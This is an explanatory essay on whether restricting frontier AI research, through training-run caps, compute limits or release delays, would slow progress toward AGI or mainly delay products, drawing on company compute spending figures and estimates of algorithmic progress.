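# Would restricting frontier AI research slow the path to AGI, or mainly products and deployment?

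## The question and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build one. Proposals to slow them down would cap the size of their training runs, ration their computing power ("compute"), ban certain research, or delay the public release of finished models. People who study these proposals disagree about whether they would postpone AGI or mainly products.

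Definitions of AGI vary. At a conference in November 2026, the neurotechnology entrepreneur Max Hodak said that today's models already count as AGI, as Constantin reported in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (2026). Under a definition that loose, restrictions cannot delay AGI, so the dispute only makes sense for AGI in the stricter sense.

People who expect restrictions to delay AGI itself base their argument on compute. Models have become more capable as developers trained them with more of it, so slower growth in compute should mean slower gains. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a mathematical model of this argument. It uses the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time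 horizon. As a check, the researchers looked at two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and the relationship was the same in both families. This supports the claim that more compute lets AI systems complete longer tasks when the method stays fixed. It doesn't show how fast methods would improve if compute grew more slowly, which is what much of the dispute is about.

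Others expect a restriction mainly to delay products, while the work that matters most for AGI continues wherever the restriction does not apply. Several of their arguments date from 2023, when forecasters and safety advocates debated a ban on training models larger than GPT-4. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of that debate, includes the claim that a six-month pause might slow the improvement of methods only "very slightly", because researchers would just have fewer big models to test ideas on. Most people also thought that companies needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run. If so, a six-month pause would not stop any of those runs. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that new laboratories would open where the ban did not apply and that legal ones would use technicalities to stay under the limit. These were predictions, and the summary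 gives no measurement to support "very slightly". Researchers who think AGI needs a different way of learning from today's large language models have another reason to doubt that a restriction would slow AGI, since they think it would target the wrong work.

Restrictions might instead slow the path to AGI and leave deployment, the use of finished models, almost unchanged. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* argues that if companies stopped building anything stronger tomorrow, people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do today. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose increasing deployment. In their worked example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January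 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI systems do the AI research, by a year. Restrictions would still delay any product that needs a stronger model.

### One model from idea to product

Suppose a laboratory's researchers think of a better way for a model to keep track of a long document. They train small models with and without the change and compare the results. The computing power a laboratory uses for its many trials of this kind is its experiment compute. If the change works well, the researchers use it in a large training run, in which thousands of chips work for weeks or months while the model learns to predict an enormous body of text. Engineers call this stage pretraining and measure its size in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations. In the next stage, post-training, the model practises on tasks with checkable answers, such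 as programming exercises, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

At this stage the ability exists, but no customer has seen it. The laboratory tests the model, and its staff start to use it. The model is released to the public later. The ability must then be turned into something a hospital or an accounting firm will pay for, by connecting it to their software and reducing its error rate until they trust it.

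Internal use feeds back into the earlier stages, because a model that writes code and runs experiments helps build its successor. This is called recursive self-improvement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of this effect.

A cap on training runs limits pretraining, and also post-training if the drafters choose to count it. Researchers can still develop ideas and run small trials, and companies can still offer existing products. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants an indefinite pause on the biggest runs, with exemptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Constantin reports that Hendrycks would let laboratories keep selling inference, which means running trained models for customers.

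Less compute for experiments means fewer trials, so the effect comes earlier, before developers have settled the recipe for a large run. Larsen and Dean's cap is the nearest current proposal, though it covers all capability research and would presumably limit large runs too. The policy analyst Anton Leicht is doubtful about limits of this type. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), he writes that they are popular because officials can measure them easily, but that they also look fairly easy to game.

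A ban on publishing research restricts less than a ban on the research itself, because a laboratory can still use the ideas it may not share. A ban can also cover a single research tool. Amodei has proposed a waiting period during which a company may not use its newest model to improve the next one, though it could still pursue any idea by other means. Such a rule depends on knowing how a company uses its chips. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every restriction on the inputs to AI research, including a delay on internal use, needs audited reports of compute, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

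Limits on release take effect after a model is finished. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count a longer hold before release as pacing, since capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory. Some deployment rules can also restrict development. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes (and criticises) a scheme in which outside auditors judge a company's argument that a model is safe to deploy. A company that fails to convince them must halt development until it has addressed their concerns. Revenue from releases also funds research, so even a simple hold on release might slow research if it lasted long enough.

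### The slowdown factor

The slowdown factor puts these effects on one scale. It is the time to a milestone under a restriction divided by the time without it:

*S* = *T*(with restriction) / *T*(without restriction)

If a milestone would take three years without restrictions but takes twelve with them, its slowdown factor is 4 and the delay is nine years. A factor of 1 means no effect. AGI and the next generation of products each have their own factor. People who expect restrictions to delay AGI put its factor well above 1, while those who expect the decisive work to continue anyway put it close to 1 and the factor for products higher. Larsen and Dean aim for a high factor for AGI and a factor near 1, or even below it, for the spread of existing services.

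The slowdown factor for one route to AGI can be much larger than the factor for AGI itself. Suppose large language models would lead to AGI in five years and a rival method would in eight. If a restriction makes the language-model route take four times as long, that route now takes twenty years. AGI then arrives by the rival method after eight years, so its slowdown factor is 8/5, or 1.6.

The delay caused by a temporary restriction also depends on when it is measured. Chips keep improving during a pause, and some participants in the 2023 debate feared that companies would use the better chips to catch up in one jump when the pause ended. Astral Codex Ten discusses this problem as "compute overhang". A comparison of models on the last day of a six-month pause might show six months of delay, but much of that delay could be gone a year later.

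### Which work is "core"

The core path is the work that determines when AGI arrives. A delay in one area of research postpones AGI only if everything else AGI needs is ready, so nobody can know which work was on the core path until AGI exists and it is clear when each part was finished. If AGI comes from larger versions of today's models, the big training runs will have been core, but many of them will have been product development if it comes from a method found in a small experiment.

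Some work, such as building a programming assistant, is hard to classify as research or product development even in principle. It looks like last-mile work, since a company takes an ability its model already has and sells it to software firms. But if Amodei is right about what has driven progress since the summer of 2026, laboratories now also use that ability to build their next models. A restriction that exempted programming assistants as products would then leave part of the research unrestricted.

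Public launches are a poor measure of the core path, although they are the most visible sign of progress. Their timing depends on safety tests, spare chips and competitors' actions, as well as on when the ability appeared. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic disclosed on 30 November 2026 that unreleased versions of its Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which underlies two major security standards. A count of launches would have missed this work. It would also overstate progress on the core path at a company that had stopped training stronger models but kept releasing new products through last-mile work alone.

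### What people asked for in 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, whose models are at or near the highest capability of the time, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing "automated AI development", meaning AI research done by AI systems. They wanted the means to slow that research if the need arises, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used "pacing" to mean moderating when developers produce AIs above a given level of capability, regardless of when they release them.

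Amodei's essay of September went further. He wanted companies to slow the improvement of capabilities without halting model training. Companies would take the time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators with the same access as employees would check that they had. After that, he hoped for common limits among companies in democratic countries and, as far as possible, an agreement with authoritarian governments. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him, Business Standard reported. President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* attributes his refusal to fear of losing ground to China. China called the proposal a Cold War tactic, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

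On 30 November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). By then the White House had taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and had published an accord recommending oversight similar to his embedded evaluators. Neither measure, as he describes it, limits the speed of research. He still calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and asks instead for a law that would impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors. The law would also block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposes no values for the thresholds. On the same day Sam Altman and Greg Brockman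 of OpenAI proposed limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human capabilities, which leaves open how to slow development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and governments then to negotiate an international slowdown.

Lifland also estimated the effects of Amodei's measures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research inside the company continued. In a passage reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland's model gives a median delay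 of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. For the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, the median delay is about two months for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. If the automation of white-collar work, which comes close to AGI in the strict sense, were three years away, a five-month delay would mean a slowdown factor of about 1.14. The distributions behind these medians are wide, and the estimates come from a group that wants much stronger measures and has no reason to exaggerate the effect of these.

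## Where laboratories put their computing power and researchers

A cap on the size of training runs would apply to a small part of leading laboratories' spending on compute. The best-known evidence is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024. Serving customers took $1.8 billion, or 26%, and research and development (R&D) took the other $5 billion. Within R&D, the final training runs for the models OpenAI released cost only about $500 million. The remaining $4.5 billion paid for experiments, basic research, artificial training data and other unreleased work.

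### How Epoch AI built the estimate

The totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and that journalists also saw. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI was spreading its research compute costs over "multiple years" in its accounts, so the $1 billion was only part of what it had spent. Epoch AI assumed a two-year period and doubled the $1 billion. It then added training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separated them.

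OpenAI had not published the cost of its final runs, and Epoch AI had to work it out model by model. It counted models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. The most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought its training used between 40,000 and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million:

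63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations in each training run and then the price of renting enough chips to do them. Some of these estimates are very rough. OpenAI made reasoning models such as o1 by training an existing model further, and Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took from 1% to 30% of the compute used to train the original.

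Adding the low ends of the three GPT-4.5 ranges gives about $130 million, and adding the high ends gives about $1.2 billion. Even at $1.2 billion, final runs would make up only about a quarter of R&D compute. The two-year assumption matters less, because if OpenAI spread its research bill over three years, R&D compute would be $6 billion and the share of final runs would fall from 10% to 8%. The bigger problem for judging a cap is that Epoch AI counted only released models. If OpenAI trained a huge model and abandoned it, the estimate would count that run as an experiment, although a cap would have stopped it.

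The investor documents also included projections for the last quarter of 2024, and they presumably left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. OpenAI's audited accounts, since reported in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, put 2024 R&D costs at $7.81 billion and "cost of revenue", the expense of providing the service, at $2.65 billion. Both are higher than the compute estimates, as expected, since they can also include salaries and other expenses. They are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate but can't confirm the share spent on final runs.

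MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers much smaller than OpenAI, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the cost of training the models each company had released, in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. In a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million. Final training runs accounted for about 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI.

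To estimate these shares, Denain and Wu divided each model's training FLOP by the chips' probable speed, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price. They did not know the exact speed or price, so they drew both at random from plausible ranges 50,000 times to see how much the results varied. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because Denain and Wu could remove the video models' final runs but not the experiments behind them.

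These figures are all shares of spending. A dollar spent on experiments buys less computation than a dollar spent on final runs, because chips sit idle between trials and some jobs fail. If experiments were half as efficient as final runs, final runs with 10% of the spending would account for about 18% of the computation.

Both Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent far more on experiments than on final runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that companies behind the frontier still need experiments, even when they can copy what worked for the leaders. Copying may still reduce how many they need. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train on its answers. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

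### Newer figures for Anthropic and OpenAI

The prospectus Anthropic filed for its planned stock-market listing in October 2026 is the best source on how a leading developer now divides its compute. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which at most $2.38 billion went to serving paying customers. Grandhi's *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* (2026) gives the same two amounts. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access to Claude took at most another $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and the use of Claude inside the company. A year earlier, these uses took at least 51%.

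Over those twelve months Anthropic's revenue rose fourteenfold, while the cost of serving customers rose only 2.3-fold. Serving had become more efficient, but chips were also scarce. Anthropic says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. It could have served more of them by doing less research, so the 66% is partly the company's choice. Larsen and Dean's example of a company with 64% of its compute in capability research also seems realistic given this figure, if a little high, since Anthropic's 66% includes safety research and internal use.

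OpenAI's figures for 2025 are harder to interpret. According to TechSpot, its R&D expenses rose to $19.18 billion and its cost of revenue to $7.5 billion. Part of each went to Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI had relied on in 2024. Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* lists $10.59 billion in payments to Microsoft for R&D and $6.05 billion for cost of revenue. If all of this money bought compute, 64% of it went to research and 36% to serving customers. But some of it may have paid for other things, and these figures exclude any compute that OpenAI rented elsewhere.

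Other estimates for 2025 put the split closer to even. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D compute, and Sacra, which compiles data on private companies, puts inference at $8.4 billion. Sacra's number is higher than OpenAI's entire cost of revenue, so it may include free accounts that OpenAI records under another heading, or it may be wrong. Epoch AI (2026) also estimated inference at $4 billion for August to December 2025, but it scaled that figure from public estimates for the whole year, so the figure is not an independent check.

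Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Sacra projects $14.1 billion for inference. On these figures, serving customers would take 28% of compute spending, close to the share at Anthropic, but the two numbers come from different sources and OpenAI's spending has since changed. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that it accelerated sharply in the second half of the year. CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026) describes a leaked company presentation that forecasts about $856 billion for computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, covering both training and running models.

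Leaked projections can be far off even near the end of a financial year. Epoch AI calculated that reports from December 2025 implied Anthropic would spend $9.7 billion that year. Anthropic's prospectus listed operating expenses of $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). Some of the gap may exist because the two figures count different expenses.

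| Company and period | Compute spending | Serving customers | R&D and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $6.8 billion | 26% | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $17 billion | 36–48% | 52–64% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | $2.33 billion | up to 49% | at least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | up to 34% | at least 66% |

Neither company has published what its final runs cost in 2025 or 2026. The share may have risen or fallen since Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5 than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably more for GPT-5's development as a whole, including experiments. It expected the final run of the next flagship model to be larger again.

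### If customer service or final runs stopped

Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 allow a rough estimate of how much a government ban on all customer use of Claude, paid and free, could have increased its research compute. The ban would have freed at most $3.02 billion of compute. Moving all of it to research would have raised compute for research and internal use from $5.93 billion to $8.95 billion, an increase of 51%. If free access cost very little, the increase would have been nearer 36%. In the first half of 2025, the same ban could have nearly doubled research compute, because customer use then took almost half of the total.

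Anthropic could probably have moved the chips to research. It runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and it has to pay for much of it whether or not it uses it. Its contract with Google, for example, commits it to at least $114.5 billion between 2026 and 2033. A company in that position has a strong reason to give idle chips to its researchers, as long as it can pay for them without revenue from customers.

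Anthropic does not disclose what share of its R&D compute goes to final training runs, but estimates for OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax range from 9.6% to 22.6%. At those shares, stopping only Anthropic's final runs would have removed between $570 million and $1.34 billion of compute, leaving between $4.6 billion and $5.4 billion for other research and internal use. If the company had also given the freed chips to its researchers, compute for that other work would have risen by 11% to 29%.

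This second result probably understates the effect of a ban on final runs. Many experiments prepare for a final run, including the trial runs that Epoch AI says developers call "derisking runs", and some of them would lose their purpose without one. Other experiments are themselves large enough to exceed a cap. The calculation also uses a share taken from other companies and earlier years. Still, it shows that a ban on final runs would leave most research compute in place, so the ban's effect on AGI would depend on whether researchers could learn what they needed without a large final run.

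For comparison, Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that growth rate, spending rises by 51% in about three and a half months. A ban on customer use would therefore have given Anthropic's researchers roughly the extra compute they would have had a few months later anyway. A later section discusses how much faster research goes with more compute.

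If Anthropic had stopped all training, research and internal use and given the chips to customers, the compute for serving them could have roughly tripled. Customers already wanted more than Anthropic could supply, so many of those chips would have been used. A ban on serving customers would have had a smaller effect on research.

### Research that serves products

R&D spending doesn't necessarily go toward the core path. In September 2026 Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which the company says costs about 40% less per task than Opus 5. Experiments that make a model cheaper to run are recorded as R&D, but customers benefit first. Such experiments may also help the core path, because a cheaper model lets a laboratory run more AI agents on its own research for the same money.

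Final training runs can also be product work. MiniMax's video models brought in about a third of its revenue in 2025, and one of them, Hailuo 02, may alone account for about 40% of the company's spending on final runs. A cap that stopped the Hailuo 02 run would have kept MiniMax from releasing a product, but it would have delayed AGI only if AGI depends on generating video.

Internal use is still harder to classify. A lawyer at Anthropic asking Claude to summarise a contract and a researcher asking it to code an experiment both count as internal use. Research use appears to be growing fast. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling about every month. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement.

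Leading developers also account for only part of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI thinks most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. It has no precise figure for each of the five best-resourced developers, but it considers the evidence good enough to estimate their share. A limit on those five would therefore leave many chips unrestricted, though most of those chips are used for other work, and a company would need many of them in one place to train a frontier model. Chip ownership doesn't reliably show who uses the chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), some developers rent most of theirs from other companies. SpaceX develops its own models but also rents capacity to Anthropic and Google.

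### People and papers

Anthropic's staff grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 at the end of September 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). That is growth of about 2.7 times a year, slower than the growth of its compute spending. The total includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers, so it doesn't show how many people work on new models.

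OpenAI's 2024 spending gives a rough idea of how much of its staff worked in research. If compute took $5 billion of its $7.81 billion R&D spending, about $2.8 billion was left for research staff, data and other costs. OpenAI also spent $1.11 billion on sales and marketing and about $900 million on general administration, so R&D would make up almost 60% of its spending outside compute and customer service. The share of employees in research was probably lower, because AI researchers earn much more than most office staff. Companies also usually record the engineers who build their products under R&D, so even a correct figure for R&D staff would not separate work on the core path from last-mile work. The same calculation is impossible for Anthropic because Epoch AI could not separate the company's staff costs from its other expenses.

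People are harder to reassign than chips. Chips that serve customers can run experiments instead, but salespeople can't design those experiments. A ban on serving customers would therefore free up to a third of Anthropic's compute and many of its employees, but perhaps few people able to do frontier research, mainly product engineers. Researchers also need a lot of compute. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 comes to about $1.1 million for each of its 5,300 employees, and far more for each researcher. If a restriction took away the compute used for experiments, its researchers would keep their knowledge and ideas but have little with which to test them.

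Researchers move between employers, and some take a whole research programme with them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several recent moves. Tim Brooks worked on OpenAI's video model Sora, led Google DeepMind's work on simulated worlds, and then went to Meta. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer (the design behind today's language models), left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Yann LeCun left Meta and David Silver left Google DeepMind, and both started companies to pursue methods they think the field has neglected in favour of language models.

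Epoch AI notes that researchers move in both directions between laboratories with a lot of compute and those with less. Some have gone from OpenAI to Mistral AI, a French company, and many go from universities, which have little compute, to industry. These examples show that researchers can move, including across borders, but not how often they do, so we can't use them to estimate how many would leave a country that restricted AI research.

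Counting published papers on language models would show what universities and open laboratories work on much better than what the companies closest to AGI work on. Closed laboratories publish little of what they learn from their experiments, and experiments and other unreleased work took most of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The count would also give equal weight to a paper that tests a finished chatbot on medical questions and one that introduces a better training method, although only the second could bring AGI closer. A high share of papers on language models might mean that the field has committed to them, or just that they are cheap and convenient to study.

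### Money behind other methods

Two groups of methods have attracted most of the recent money for alternatives to language models. World models learn, often from video, to predict how an environment changes, so a system can foresee the results of an action. In pure reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error instead of imitating human text. Transformer reports that AMI Labs, LeCun's company, raised over $1 billion with no plans to earn revenue. World Labs, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded, raised $1 billion, and another world-model company, Odyssey, raised $310 million. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised over $1 billion for reinforcement learning and has no product yet.

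Unreasonable Labs is far smaller, with $13.5 million. It combines a language model with symbolic reasoning, an older approach to AI that uses explicit rules and concepts. Because its method still needs a language model, a limit on language models could affect it too.

The five funding rounds total a little over $3.3 billion, about what Anthropic spent on compute in an average month of the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic has raised $141 billion since its founding, more than forty times as much as the five rounds combined. These companies can therefore buy far less computing power than the leading developers.

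They are not as tiny when measured by how many people they can employ. If a researcher costs $1 million a year, $1 billion pays for 200 researchers for five years, provided they need few chips. That is enough for a serious research group, and people matter more than chips if a new method of learning can be found in small experiments. But if the method becomes useful only at the scale of today's language models, $1 billion would pay for little of the work needed. Oliver Cameron, the head of Odyssey, compares current general-purpose world models to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

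Figures for start-up funding also leave out what large companies spend on the same ideas. Google DeepMind has built Genie 3, which turns a written description into an interactive scene. Meta hired Brooks to work on models of this kind, and Microsoft is developing models that generate video-game environments. OpenAI hired Shazeer to study new designs for AI models. The figures for R&D compute don't list this spending separately, but it could be large. If OpenAI had devoted 5% of its estimated R&D compute spending in 2025 to alternatives, that would have been $450 million, more than Odyssey's entire round. Limits on experiment compute at the largest companies would apply to this work as well as to their work on language models. The limits would affect AMI Labs or Ineffable Intelligence only if they also covered much smaller developers.

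## How a cap on training runs would act

A cap on training runs limits how much compute a developer may put into one model. It does not limit how well the developer uses that compute. Better methods and data can make up for a smaller run, and researchers combine the two in a quantity called effective compute:

*E* = *C* × *A*

Here *C* is training compute in FLOP and *A* is the efficiency of the methods relative to a base year. If a new technique halves the compute a model needs to reach a given level of capability, *A* doubles.

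Suppose *C* grows fivefold a year and *A* threefold, so that *E* grows fifteenfold. Capability tends to rise by about the same amount each time *E* is multiplied by the same number, so logarithms are a natural way to measure how much each factor contributes. The logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and the logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so 59% of the growth comes from training compute and 41% from methods. If a cap froze *C* today and *A* kept growing as before, AI would improve at 41% of its former pace. The slowdown factor would be about 2.5, so a milestone two years away would take about five years.

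Without a cap, *C* might not keep growing fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that developers will find it harder to expand their stock of chips quickly. They could still enlarge their training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by using a bigger share of their chips for training. If *C* then only doubled each year, a cap would slow progress less, and freezing *C* would leave 61% of the pace. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. With *A* growing threefold, that implies 3.3-fold growth in *C*, and a freeze would leave 48% of the pace.

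### How fast methods improve

The threefold rate for *A* comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of language model pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Later estimates are mostly higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists estimates of 6-, 16- and 20-fold. Its author's best guess is tenfold including post-training, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold.

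Much of the disagreement comes from limited data. Developers often don't publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it, and they have done so for only some models. One method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and measure how quickly that minimum falls. A single pair of releases can distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and had used about a fifth of the compute. At that monthly rate, methods would improve 5¹²-fold, or about 240 million-fold, in a year.

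The other method, which Ho and colleagues used, fits a statistical model to all the data at once. They assumed that every laboratory had equally good techniques at any given time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make their estimated rate much too high or too low. Benchmark scores are a problem for both methods because developers increasingly train their models to do well on the tests.

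The estimates also measure different things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, measured "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls after someone has first reached it. For models from 2023 to 2025, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a median of 16-fold a year. Weighting the capability levels by the author's own judgment gives an average of 60-fold, the figure in the title. But the author expects about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

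Catch-up can be so fast partly because followers can copy leaders. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Estimates of catch-up usually include only the small model's compute, although someone had to train the large one first. Distillation alone doesn't take the follower past the leader. Catch-up rates therefore show how quickly the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities falls, and they probably overstate how quickly better methods would produce new abilities under a cap.

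### A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

Some proposals would set the limit far below the largest current runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for MIRI, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and could do smaller ones freely. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. Their limit would rule out new training runs as large as those for DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) or gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴).

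If a capability needs a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, 500 times the limit, and *A* grows by a factor *a* each year, a developer could reach it legally after ln 500 / ln *a* years. The table gives this time for several values of *a*. It also shows the effect of merely freezing *C* when it would otherwise have grown fivefold a year.

| Yearly growth of *A* | Pace left if *C* is frozen | Slowdown factor of a freeze | Years until 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP shrinks to 10²⁴ |
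|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 30% | 3.3 | 9.0 |
| 3× | 41% | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 6× | 53% | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 10× | 59% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 16× | 63% | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 50× | 71% | 1.4 | 1.6 |

The catch-up rates apply to a capability that someone has already reached. If those rates held under a ban, two or three years would be a better guess than almost six.

AGI is beyond any existing model, so a lower cap would delay it for longer. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times the effective compute of a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run with today's methods. With *E* growing fifteenfold a year, it would arrive in 3.4 years. If a cap froze *C* at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and *A* grew threefold a year, it would take 8.4 years, or 2.5 times as long. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP it would take 14 years, or 4.1 times as long. The 10,000 is arbitrary, but the lower cap adds 5.7 years whatever the true number is. Companies could still sell models they had trained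 before the cap and build products around them. A low cap would therefore hold back AGI much more than products that rely on present abilities.

Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit to become more capable over time, potentially much more, which is why their treaty also restricts research on methods. Governments could instead keep lowering the limit. To hold capability constant while *A* grew threefold a year, they would have to lower it from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in 4.2 years. If *A* grew tenfold a year, they would have to do so in two years.

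Lower limits are harder to enforce. The treaty would allow groups of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored data centres. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach a limit of 10²².

### Gains that depend on scale

All these figures are based on the assumption that methods would keep improving at the old rate after *C* stopped growing. That may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that some of the most important past improvements saved little compute in small training runs and a great deal in large ones.

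They began with ablations, experiments in which researchers change one part of a model and measure how much more compute it then needs to reach the same accuracy. They swapped individual parts of a small transformer for older versions. Most of the improvements they tested cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, the type of network many language models used before the transformer appeared in 2017. All the improvements together, including the move from LSTM to transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

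Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating the trend to the largest runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77. They also compared the modern transformer with one that lacked several improvements made since 2017, and the modern one's advantage stayed about the same at every size.

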